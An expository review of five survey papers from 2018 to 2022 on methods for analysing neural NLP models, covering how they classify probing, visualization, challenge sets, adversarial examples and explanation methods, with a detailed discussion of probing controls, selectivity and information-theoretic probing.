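# Surveys of neural NLP analysis methods, 2018 to 2022, and how they classified the field

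## The models, the methods and the surveys

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, classification and question answering. During the 2010s, neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, replaced older systems on most of these tasks. They were more accurate and much harder to understand. Researchers published studies of what these networks learn about language and how they reach their outputs, and between 2018 and 2022 five survey papers collected these studies and classified them by method.

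Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe older systems as feature-engineered. People decided in advance which properties of a text mattered, such as a word's part of speech or its ending, and a statistical model learned how much weight to give each one. In theory, anyone could check whether a system relied on parts of speech by looking up their weights. Belinkov and Glass have some doubts about this, since a model with very many features is also hard to interpret. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, list rules, decision trees and logistic regression among "white box" techniques of this kind.

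An end-to-end network, by contrast, learns from examples every step between the input text and the output. Its designers don't define "noun" for it, and its internal numbers have no labels. It may still develop something equivalent to "noun", because that helps it translate or predict. Much of the analysis literature is about whether it has done so, and where in the network the information is.

### Networks, attention and BERT

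To process a sentence such as "The letters from the lawyer were kind," a neural network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which NLP researchers call a word embedding. Training sets the numbers. The method in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting which words occur nearby in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) describes how country names form one cluster and composers' names another. Some relations between words also work as arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result closer to Paris than to any other word. These embeddings are static, so "letters" has the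 same vector whether the letters come from a lawyer or from the alphabet.

Until about 2017, the usual design for combining the words of a sentence was the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running state. The state at step t, written h_t, depends on the previous state h_(t−1) and on the word at t. When the network reaches "were" in "letters from the lawyer were", it can use only the information about "letters" that remains in the state after the steps for "from", "the" and "lawyer". The most popular variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control what the state keeps. Recurrent networks are also slow to train, because each step has to wait for the one before.

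Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their design, the Transformer, connects every word to every other word directly, through a calculation called attention. From each word's current vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update "were", it multiplies the query of "were" with the key of every word in the sentence (a dot product, which gives one number per word), divides the results by a constant, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for "were" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole sentence at once:

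Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. If "letters" gets a weight of 0.6, its value vector is multiplied by 0.6 and added to the sum, which brings information about the plural subject to the verb's position in one step.

An attention head is a component that does this calculation once. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned way of making queries, keys and values, then merges their outputs and passes each word's vector through another small network. The next layer repeats the process on the result. Since attention by itself ignores word order, the model first adds position information to the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues built their translation system from an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation.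 Each has six layers, with eight heads per layer. They remarked in passing that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, and other researchers soon began testing this.

Much of the later analysis concentrates on BERT, a Transformer encoder without the decoder. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described it in *BERT* (2018) and released it in two main sizes. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable parameters. The large version has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Training runs in two stages.

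The first stage, pre-training, needs no human labels. A program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model has to predict them from the text on both sides. Given "The letters from the lawyer ___ kind", it should rate "were" as more likely than "was", which is easier if it has identified "letters" as the subject. Learning grammar therefore helps the model make better predictions, even though nobody sets grammar as a task. Because the blank never occurs when people later use the model, the program puts in a blank for only 80% of the chosen tokens, substitutes a random token for 10% and leaves 10% unchanged. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another in the source, which was true of half the pairs. The training text contained 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

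In the second stage, fine-tuning, a user adds one output layer and continues training the whole model on labelled examples of a task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. This took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. BERT set new records on eleven tasks, and anyone could download it.

Unlike a static embedding, BERT's vector for "letters" changes from layer to layer and from sentence to sentence, because each layer mixes in the surrounding words. The representation of a word or sentence is the vector that a network computes for it at a given layer, and most of the methods below start from these vectors. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, explain why so many studies of BERT followed its release. BERT clearly worked, but it was much less clear why. Its size made it hard to repeat the pre-training with parts of the design left out,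 so researchers studied the finished model instead.

### Probes, heatmaps and test sentences

Probing is a way to find out what information a representation contains. A researcher runs many sentences through a trained network whose weights are fixed, saves the vector for each word, and trains a separate small classifier on those vectors to predict a property that linguists have annotated. In the example, the classifier would receive only the vector for "letters" and have to predict "plural noun". If it does well on words outside its training set, the property can be decoded from the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the earliest studies of this kind, on static word embeddings, to 2015.

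In visualization, researchers inspect a model's attention weights or neuron activity by eye. A heatmap of one attention head is a grid with the sentence's words along both sides, where the shade of each cell shows the attention weight. A dark cell where the row for "were" meets the column for "letters" would suggest that the head links verbs to their subjects. Researchers can also colour each word by the activity of a single neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for one dimension of the output of any component, so a layer of BERT base has 768 neurons and an attention head has 64. In neuron analysis, researchers search for the few neurons that respond to, say, plural nouns.

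Other methods judge a model by its answers. A challenge set consists of sentences written to test a particular point, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. In "The letters from the lawyer were kind", the noun nearest the verb is singular, so a model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "was". A test set drawn from ordinary text contains few such sentences. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets right, changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier might mark the sentence about the letters as positive in tone, but mark it as negative once someone misspells "kind" as "knid", a change that a human reader would hardly notice.

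The remaining family of methods explains single predictions, for example by identifying which words led the classifier to call this sentence positive. The explanation is often a saliency score for each word, presumably highest here for "kind". It is harder to tell whether such a score reflects what happened inside the network, and researchers disagree about it.

### Older roots and the first workshop

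Belinkov and Glass trace this kind of work back to the 1980s. In a 1986 book chapter, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn verb stems into past tenses, both regular (walk, walked) and irregular (go, went), without giving it explicit rules. They wanted a model of how children acquire these forms, so they tracked the network's performance throughout training. They also built a version with eight input and eight output units, small enough to describe completely. The chapter set off a long dispute over whether knowledge of language consists of rules. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and could not say who had won, though they thought the chapter's core ideas had become part of the study of language.

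Jeffrey Elman's experiments of 1989 to 1991 come closer to current practice. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words each. The vocabulary had 29 words, and the code for each word contained no information about its class. After six passes through the text, he froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the state of the network's 150 hidden units at every word, rather than its predictions. He then averaged the states for each word and clustered the averages. The clusters separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, then humans from animals. Except for the final clustering, a modern probing study follows roughly the same procedure.

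A year later Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, turned to sentences like "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys" across an intervening clause. He reduced the hidden states to the few directions in which they varied most, plotted the network's path word by word, and found that the states encoded the grammatical relations the task required. Elman acknowledged that the artificial grammar covered very little of the complexity of natural language and left out meaning altogether.

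Elman notes in a footnote to the 1990 paper that Tony Plate had warned him the averaging could produce the clusters by itself. A hidden state depends heavily on the words just before it, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of word, so their average hidden states would look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered the individual occurrences.

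A similar problem arose again in October 2018 at the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, held at the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, the organizers Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, a lot for a specialised workshop. The field was young enough that probing still went by four names: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. At the workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that classifiers trained to read parts of speech from the states of recurrent networks with random, untrained weights reached quite high accuracy. Their explanation was that even a random network's state records which words are nearby. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that a successful classifier does not prove that the network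 under study has learned syntax, since the classifier may be doing the learning.

The workshop became a yearly event. BlackboxNLP scheduled its ninth edition for 28 October 2026 in Budapest. Its 2026 reproducibility challenge invites participants to recheck published results, including against random and trivial baselines, which addresses a worry Plate raised in 1990.

### The five surveys

| Survey | First posted | Published | Subject | Size |
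|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | 2018 | 2019 | Analysis methods for neural NLP in general | No total given; online tables list studies on linguistic information, challenge sets and adversarial examples |
| Rogers and colleagues | 2020 | 2020 | How BERT works and what it encodes | Over 150 studies |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 2020 | 2020 | Explaining the predictions of NLP models | 50 papers from four conferences, 2013 to 2019 |
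| Belinkov | 2021 | 2022 | Probing classifiers | A short critical review |
| Sajjad and colleagues | 2021 | 2022 | Individual neurons | No total given; compares methods on seven attributes |

The surveys mostly cover different topics, partly by design. Belinkov refers readers to Danilevsky and colleagues for explanation methods and to Rogers and colleagues for BERT. Danilevsky and colleagues write for the end user who wants to know why a system gave a particular answer, and they leave out work on a model's general behaviour, which is most of what the other four cover. Sajjad and colleagues note that earlier surveys dealt with how much knowledge a representation contains as a whole, and they examine how that knowledge is spread over single neurons. Other surveys appeared in these years, including *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), which sorts the methods into causal and non-causal.

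The five surveys are not independent opinions, because Yonatan Belinkov wrote one and co-wrote another. His 2021 review takes up a complaint from the earlier survey that probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation. Belinkov and Glass finished that earlier survey around the end of 2018, about two months after the BERT paper came out, and many of their examples are recurrent networks for translation or word prediction. The 2020 primer by Rogers and colleagues is about a single Transformer. When the two disagree about what "neural networks" learn, the reason may be that they describe different models.

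## How the surveys selected and sorted studies

Belinkov and Glass arranged their survey by theme, with a section each on linguistic information in networks, visualization, challenge sets, adversarial examples and the explanation of predictions. A sixth section, "Other methods", covers the rest. A single study can easily fit two or three of the themes, because linguistic information is something to look for, visualization is a way of looking, and a challenge set is a kind of test data.

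Within the theme of linguistic information, they sort studies by method, linguistic property and network component. For example, a 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the encoders of two translation networks, one from English to French and one from English to German. Its method is classification, the properties include part of speech, tense and voice, and the component is "RNN states" (recurrent neural network states).

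Belinkov and Glass (2019), in *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP*, the survey's companion website, give this kind of detail in three tables.

| Table | Subject | What the columns record | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM1 | Linguistic information in networks | Component, property, method | 42 |
| SM2 | Challenge sets | Task, phenomena, languages, size, construction | 18 |
| SM3 | Adversarial examples | Attacker's knowledge, targeted or not, unit of text changed, task | 22 |

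In SM1, 28 of the 42 rows list some form of classification as a method, consistent with the survey's description of it as the most common approach. The remaining rows list methods such as clustering, correlation and likelihood comparisons. About a dozen rows concern speech or other sound. Only two mention a Transformer or self-attention, and none mentions BERT, so the table mostly covers recurrent networks and word and sentence embeddings.

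SM2 is also lopsided, with six of its 18 rows for machine translation and six for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Eleven rows are in English only. The sets range from 400 hand-written examples to about 1.35 million automatically collected ones. In SM3, twelve rows describe black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, and ten describe white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access. Five rows include targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, and four of these are white-box.

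The three tables have 82 rows and cite 83 different papers. Some rows cover two papers, and two papers appear in two tables. One of the repeated papers is a 2016 study of subject-verb agreement by Linzen and colleagues. It is correctly listed in SM1 as evidence about what recurrent states contain and in SM2 as the challenge set with 1.35 million examples. Visualization, explanation and "Other methods" have no table, so counting the studies in those themes requires going through the text.

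### Other ways to divide the same work

Rogers and colleagues cover only one model, and they organize most of their primer around what BERT knows and where. They go through syntactic, semantic and world knowledge, and then look for linguistic knowledge in BERT's embeddings, attention heads and layers. A result from a probe can therefore appear next to a result from a fill-in-the-blank test on the same phenomenon, which makes disagreements easier to spot, but a reader who wants to know how far to trust a finding has to check which method produced it.

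A simpler division separates structural methods, which examine the inside of a model, from behavioral methods, which examine its answers. Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick used this division in a tutorial at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Potts uses the same two headings in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a handout for a Stanford course on language understanding. He puts adversarial testing and adversarial training under behavioral evaluation, and probing and feature attribution (saliency scores for the input words) under structural evaluation.

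Several methods fall on both sides of this division. A white-box attack uses the model's internal gradients to find an input that produces a wrong answer, so it needs structural access to get a behavioral result. Feature attribution, by contrast, does not always need structural access. LIME, a widely used explanation method from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers and fits a simple model to them. This produces word scores like those of other attribution methods without using the network's internals.

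Potts also uses "adversarial" more broadly than Belinkov and Glass do. His main example is a 2018 test by Glockner and colleagues, who replaced single words in sentence pairs from an existing inference data set. If a couple are enjoying wine outside a restaurant, it follows that they are drinking wine, but not that they are drinking champagne. Belinkov and Glass list the same study in SM2, as a challenge set of 8,193 examples, and leave it out of SM3. Their placement is more precise, because an adversarial example in the strict sense is a change that shouldn't affect the model's answer, and replacing "wine" with "champagne" changes the correct answer.

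*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by whether they explain a prediction using the input, the training data or both. Test-based methods return the most important words in the input. Training-based methods return the training examples most responsible for the prediction. Hybrid methods find the important words, then the training examples that made the model attend to those words. If a classifier calls "The letters from the lawyer were kind" positive, a test-based method might return the word "kind", and a training-based method might return a review that praised a kind waiter.

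The obvious way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too slow to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example, and x is the input whose prediction is to be explained. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L lists its rate of change with respect to each model parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training set. The result approximates how fast the loss on x would change if training gave z slightly more weight. A negative value means that z helped with this prediction. H has one row and one column for every parameter, so for BERT base it would have 110 million of each. Sun and colleagues describe one version that runs about 80 times as fast. It searches only among the training examples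 closest to x, approximates the calculation with H and spreads the work over several processors.

Probing and challenge sets do not fit naturally into this scheme, because every category concerns explaining a single prediction. Sun and colleagues also use "probing model" much more broadly than readers may expect. They apply it to any separate model added after training to interpret the main one, not only to a classifier that predicts a linguistic property.

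Danilevsky and colleagues also survey methods that explain predictions, but they sort them by how each method derives its explanation. Of the 50 papers they cover, 29 score the importance of features such as words. Eight fit a simpler surrogate model to the original, as LIME does. Seven produce rules, trees or programs, three show the steps of a derivation, and three point to similar examples. The survey treats presentation to the user separately, since the same attention scores can appear as raw numbers or as a heatmap.

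Sajjad and colleagues sort methods for analyzing single neurons into five classes: visualization, corpus-based, probing-based, causation-based and miscellaneous. They also describe each method by seven attributes. Two are the method's input and output, which differ because some methods start from a neuron and look for the concept it responds to, while others start from a concept and look for its neurons. The other five are whether the result holds for one example or a whole corpus, and whether the method scales to many neurons, requires a person to interpret its output, needs labelled data, and connects the neuron to the model's predictions.

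### One study in several places

In 2018 Anthony Bau and five co-authors posted *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They looked for neurons that behaved alike across several translation networks and found that changing some of them changed the tense of the translation. Bau's co-authors, Belinkov, Glass, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, between them wrote three of the five surveys. Although they knew the study firsthand, their surveys put it in different categories.

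Belinkov and Glass cite the study under "Other methods", as one of four that erase or mask parts of a network. That description covers the step in which the team switched neurons off, but not the search across networks or the finding that some of the neurons tracked tense, which is linguistic information. The study has no row in SM1. Another paper by the same six people, on neurons in translation and language models, has one because it used classifiers. Anyone who relied on SM1 to find work on linguistic information in single neurons would find the second paper but not the first.

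The study by Bau and colleagues falls outside the scope of Belinkov's review because of how he defines probing. A probe learns from data annotated with a property chosen in advance, but Bau and colleagues searched for neurons without such labels. Belinkov stretches the definition to cover some methods that train no classifier, such as reading a syntax tree off the attention weights, but those still predict a named property. The boundary is reasonable, though Belinkov considers it a main limitation of probing that a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, and his definition oddly excludes a study that provides evidence on this by changing a neuron and observing the translation change.

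In the neuron survey, Sajjad and colleagues put the study in the miscellaneous class, under "multi-model search". Their comparison table lists the method as taking neurons as input, returning neurons, needing no labelled data and needing a person to interpret the result. They enter "no" for causation, which is right for the search because it only measures correlation. But elsewhere in the survey they report that removing the top-ranked neurons hurt translation much more than removing random ones, and they use the study as an example of controlling a model's output. A reader who filtered the table for causal evidence would miss the study.

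The structural and behavioral headings wouldn't settle where to put Bau and colleagues' study either, since they looked inside the network and then measured its output. Sun and colleagues' scheme has no category for the study, because the study does not explain any single prediction. None of these placements is a mistake. Each scheme classifies a study only by the part relevant to that scheme's question, so if a study includes a search, a test and an application, its classification leaves out two of them.

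### How papers got in

Of the five surveys, only the one by Danilevsky and colleagues describes a selection procedure. They searched four conferences, ACL, NAACL (its North American counterpart), EMNLP and COLING, for the years 2013 to 2019, and kept papers whose titles contained words such as "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparent". They then read the resulting 107 papers and dropped 57 that did not use explanation to understand how a model arrives at its result. At least two reviewers classified each of the remaining 50 and consulted others when they disagreed.

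Danilevsky and colleagues' survey includes papers from outside its four chosen conferences, and its title search missed relevant work within them. One of the three papers in its category of global, post-hoc explanations appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference, and another appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop rather than in the main EMNLP programme. Belinkov and Glass describe a 2016 method by Lei and colleagues that picks out fragments of a text as the rationale for a prediction. The paper, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, appeared at EMNLP, one of the four conferences, but is absent from the survey's reference list, presumably because its title contains none of the search words. Danilevsky and colleagues openly accept such omissions, assuming that people who consider explainability central to their work will usually say so in the title.

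The other four surveys state no search terms, venues or inclusion rules. Belinkov and Glass write that they tried to cover as much current research as possible and had probably missed some. Readers can propose additions to the website, but later studies did not necessarily reach the tables. In his 2021 review, Belinkov refers readers to a separate list of further probing work on the project's GitHub page, which he also calls partial.

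These choices limit what the surveys' counts can show. Danilevsky and colleagues found that 46 of their 50 papers explain single predictions and only four explain a model as a whole. But they had excluded most work on a model's general behaviour before counting, and they say themselves that the low number is no surprise, so the split should not be read as a finding about the field. Their technique counts are less seriously affected. They list 29 papers that mainly score features, but more may do so, because each paper got one main label even if it used several techniques.

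Other counts from the same 50 papers are more useful. In 32 of them, the explanations were evaluated informally or not at all. The search does not obviously favour papers with weak evaluation, so this is decent evidence about papers that advertised explainability at NLP conferences in those years.

SM1 is not a sample from any defined set of studies. Six of its 42 rows report work that Belinkov or Glass co-wrote, which is normal when active researchers survey a small field, but it means that their own interests shape the proportions. Classification was probably the most common method, since it accounts for 28 of the 42 rows, but the exact share doesn't mean much. The surveys also overlap, so adding up their counts would not give the size of the literature. For example, a 2018 study by Mullenbach and colleagues used attention to explain the assignment of medical codes. Belinkov and Glass list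 it under visualization, and Danilevsky and colleagues list it under feature importance.

### The names that lasted

Later researchers mostly adopted the names of methods but not the larger classification schemes. "Probing" is the clearest example, since several other terms for it were still in use in 2018. By 2021, Belinkov used "probing classifiers" as the name of the whole framework, and Sajjad and colleagues called their corresponding class "probing-based", although they still described the classifiers as diagnostic.

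The term "challenge set" also caught on. *ACES* (2022), a collection for checking the automatic metrics that score translations, uses it in its title. Its definition is close to the one in the 2019 survey, and it traces the idea to a 1990 paper by King and Falkedal, which Belinkov and Glass had also cited. Other machine translation researchers kept using the older term, "test suite", for the same thing.

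Surveys still commonly sort attacks on text by the four properties in the columns of table SM3: the attacker's access to the model, the attacker's goal, the unit of text that changes, and the task. Belinkov and Glass adapted some of these criteria from a 2017 survey of adversarial examples by Yuan and colleagues.

The classification of work that deliberately alters a model's internal state changed the most. In 2019, Belinkov and Glass split comparable experiments between a passage on the limitations of probing and a section called "Other methods". Sajjad and colleagues put such work in a causation-based class in 2021. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for these methods, treats them as a separate "interventional" paradigm. The researcher gives the model a base sentence and a source sentence, picks one internal component, and replaces its output on the base sentence with its output on the source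 sentence. *CausalGym* places this paradigm loosely within mechanistic interpretability, a newer field in which researchers look for understandable mechanisms inside networks.

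## Probing classifiers: procedure, controls and measures

Belinkov gave probing a notation that keeps track of everything a probing score depends on. The original model, f, maps an input x to an output ŷ. Its developers train it on an original dataset D_O of pairs (x, y). The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x), and the probe, g, maps it to a predicted property ẑ. A researcher trains and tests g on a probing dataset D_P, whose pairs (x, z) combine a text with its annotation, and reports the probe's performance:

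PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

Probing performance is usually measured by accuracy. The score can change with the model being probed (f), the probing classifier (g), or the dataset used to train either one. A researcher who wants to learn about f therefore has to rule out that the result comes from g or from one of the datasets.

In the 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight, f is one of their two translation networks, x is an English sentence and y is its translation. The networks had no built-in grammar, so Shi and colleagues asked what kind of syntax they had learned, and how much. Their probe, g, was a logistic regression classifier. For each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, then picks the label with the highest sum. For "The letters from the lawyer were kind", one correct label z would be "past tense".

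The probes recovered much syntactic information about both single words and whole sentences. As Belinkov and Glass recount, the lower layer of the encoder preserved more local features and the upper layer more global, abstract ones. Comparisons between layers seem the safest use of probing because the probing dataset and the type of classifier stay the same, but later work found problems with these comparisons too.

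### What a score of 87.8 means

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The simplest comparison is with a majority baseline, which always predicts the most frequent label. If 85% of the sentences in a dataset are in the active voice, this baseline scores 85, so 87.8 is unimpressive.

For parts of speech, an even simpler system than a probe does well. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested a dictionary that looks up each word's label in the training data. The dictionary labelled 86% of English words correctly, and between 72% and 87% in four other languages. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that scored 87.8 on this task would have found almost nothing beyond the identity of each word.

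Another baseline is a network with random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with two context-sensitive layers. For the baseline, they kept ELMo's context-free word vectors but ran them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy on English parts of speech, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. With a more powerful probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the second layer, 97.1% to 97.0%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

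Researchers also compare a probe with an upper bound. Belinkov lists three options: human performance, the best result in the literature, and a dedicated model that learns to predict the property z directly from the text. A probe score of 87.8 is close to the limit if the dedicated model scores 89, but far from it if that model scores 98.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough parameters and training examples can learn a task by itself. It can memorize that "lawyer" is a noun, for example, regardless of what ELMo encodes about nouns. Baselines and upper bounds don't show whether this has happened. To measure it, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "lawyer" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as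 the real ones. Because grammar doesn't help predict random tags, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

Suppose a probe labels 878 of 1,000 test words correctly, and a copy trained on D_P,Rand, the probing dataset with random labels, gets 610 right. The probe's selectivity is the difference in accuracy, 87.8 − 61.0 = 26.8 percentage points. A larger probe might also score 87.8% on the real task but get 850 of the random labels right, for a selectivity of 2.8 points. Because the larger probe can do almost as well on a task with no linguistic content, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the representation.

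Hewitt and Liang's actual figures for ELMo's first layer are very similar to these. Their linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b) from a word's vector h, with weights A and b. Their multilayer probes add one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so they can combine features non-linearly. They also probed dependency edges, the links in a syntax tree between a word and the word it depends on, as "the" depends on "lawyer". In the control version, each word in the vocabulary has one fixed rule, which attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

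| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edge | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The 4.2 reflects rounding. The paper's running text credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version with dropout, a training technique that switches off random units.)

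For part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowered selectivity by more than 20 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of constraining a probe, didn't reliably increase selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, and the probe kept an accuracy of 97.2. The results for dependency edges are harder to judge because multilayer probes were more accurate on that task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a researcher may reasonably choose a multilayer probe to extract it.

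Hewitt and Liang (2019) also found that in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They guess that the larger probe found separate clues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them itself, in which case the category came from the probe and not from ELMo.

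Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, so a probe can rely on it more there. Earlier studies had mostly concluded from accuracy that the first layer was better at parts of speech, but that conclusion is now less certain.

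The same figures show a weakness in the method. Control accuracy varies with the representation, although Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control accuracy of 71.2 on the first layer, 65.2 on the second and 75.7 on the untrained network. The probe had the same design each time, so control accuracy must also depend on how clearly a representation marks which word it belongs to.

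*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, because they test the memorization of words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

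### The case for the most powerful probe

Many researchers already preferred simple probes before they could measure selectivity. One reason, which goes back to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on probes, is that a deep network is meant to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can use. Another is that a complex probe might derive features that the network itself never uses.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this was backwards and that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that a representation h reveals about a property z:

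I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z), the entropy of the property, is the average uncertainty in bits about a word's label before seeing anything. For English parts of speech they estimate it at 3.61 bits. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. It can't be computed directly, but the average loss of any probe (its cross-entropy) is an upper limit on it, so subtracting that loss from H(z) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.

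In place of control tasks they proposed control functions, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. For example, a control function c can replace BERT's vector for "letters" in one particular sentence with a static vector for the word "letters", which discards the context. The information gain is the difference:

G(z, h, c) = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Since H(z) cancels out, the estimate is the loss of a probe on the static vectors minus the loss of a probe on BERT's vectors. The static vectors came from fastText, a standard set of word embeddings. For English parts of speech, the estimate was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

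Pimentel and colleagues repeated the measurement with a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five languages. In Basque the gain was −0.06 bits. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because removing context cannot add information. They attribute it to real probes, which learn from limited data and don't extract all the information. BERT gained on dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", in all eleven languages, by at most 12%.

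Pimentel and colleagues also had specific objections to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. The ideal solution to a control task is pure memorization, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. They saw no reason to penalize memorization, since people who know a language have memorized a great many words.

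Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most powerful probe, but their most striking result is a reason to doubt that advice. If BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, as it almost certainly does, then in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The vectors must therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would find all of it in BERT or in any other network that loses nothing, so it would measure a fact about English. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and ask the field to study ease of extraction instead. That seems right, and it means that the most powerful probe is the correct tool for measuring how much information the vectors contain, which few people studying BERT were trying to find out.

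### The reply from Zhu and Rudzicz

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended it by rearranging the same equations:

loss = H(z) − I(z; h) + KL(p ‖ q)

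Here p is the true distribution of labels given the representation, q is the probe's distribution, and KL is the gap between them. The loss can be low because the representation is informative (a large I) or because the probe fits the task well (a small KL). The equation doesn't quite refute Pimentel and colleagues, though. Because KL is never negative, even the strongest probe can only extract information that is already in the representation, including what a weaker probe would miss.

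Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If researchers measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both criteria estimate mutual information with an error equal to the KL gap on the real task minus the KL gap on the control. With perfect randomization and identical probe settings, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation. Belinkov accepted the result and described the criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

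The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, however, each word has the same label wherever it appears, and a probe predicted those labels from ELMo with 92.8% accuracy. The control functions aren't fully random either, since fastText vectors remove most of the uncertainty about English tags.

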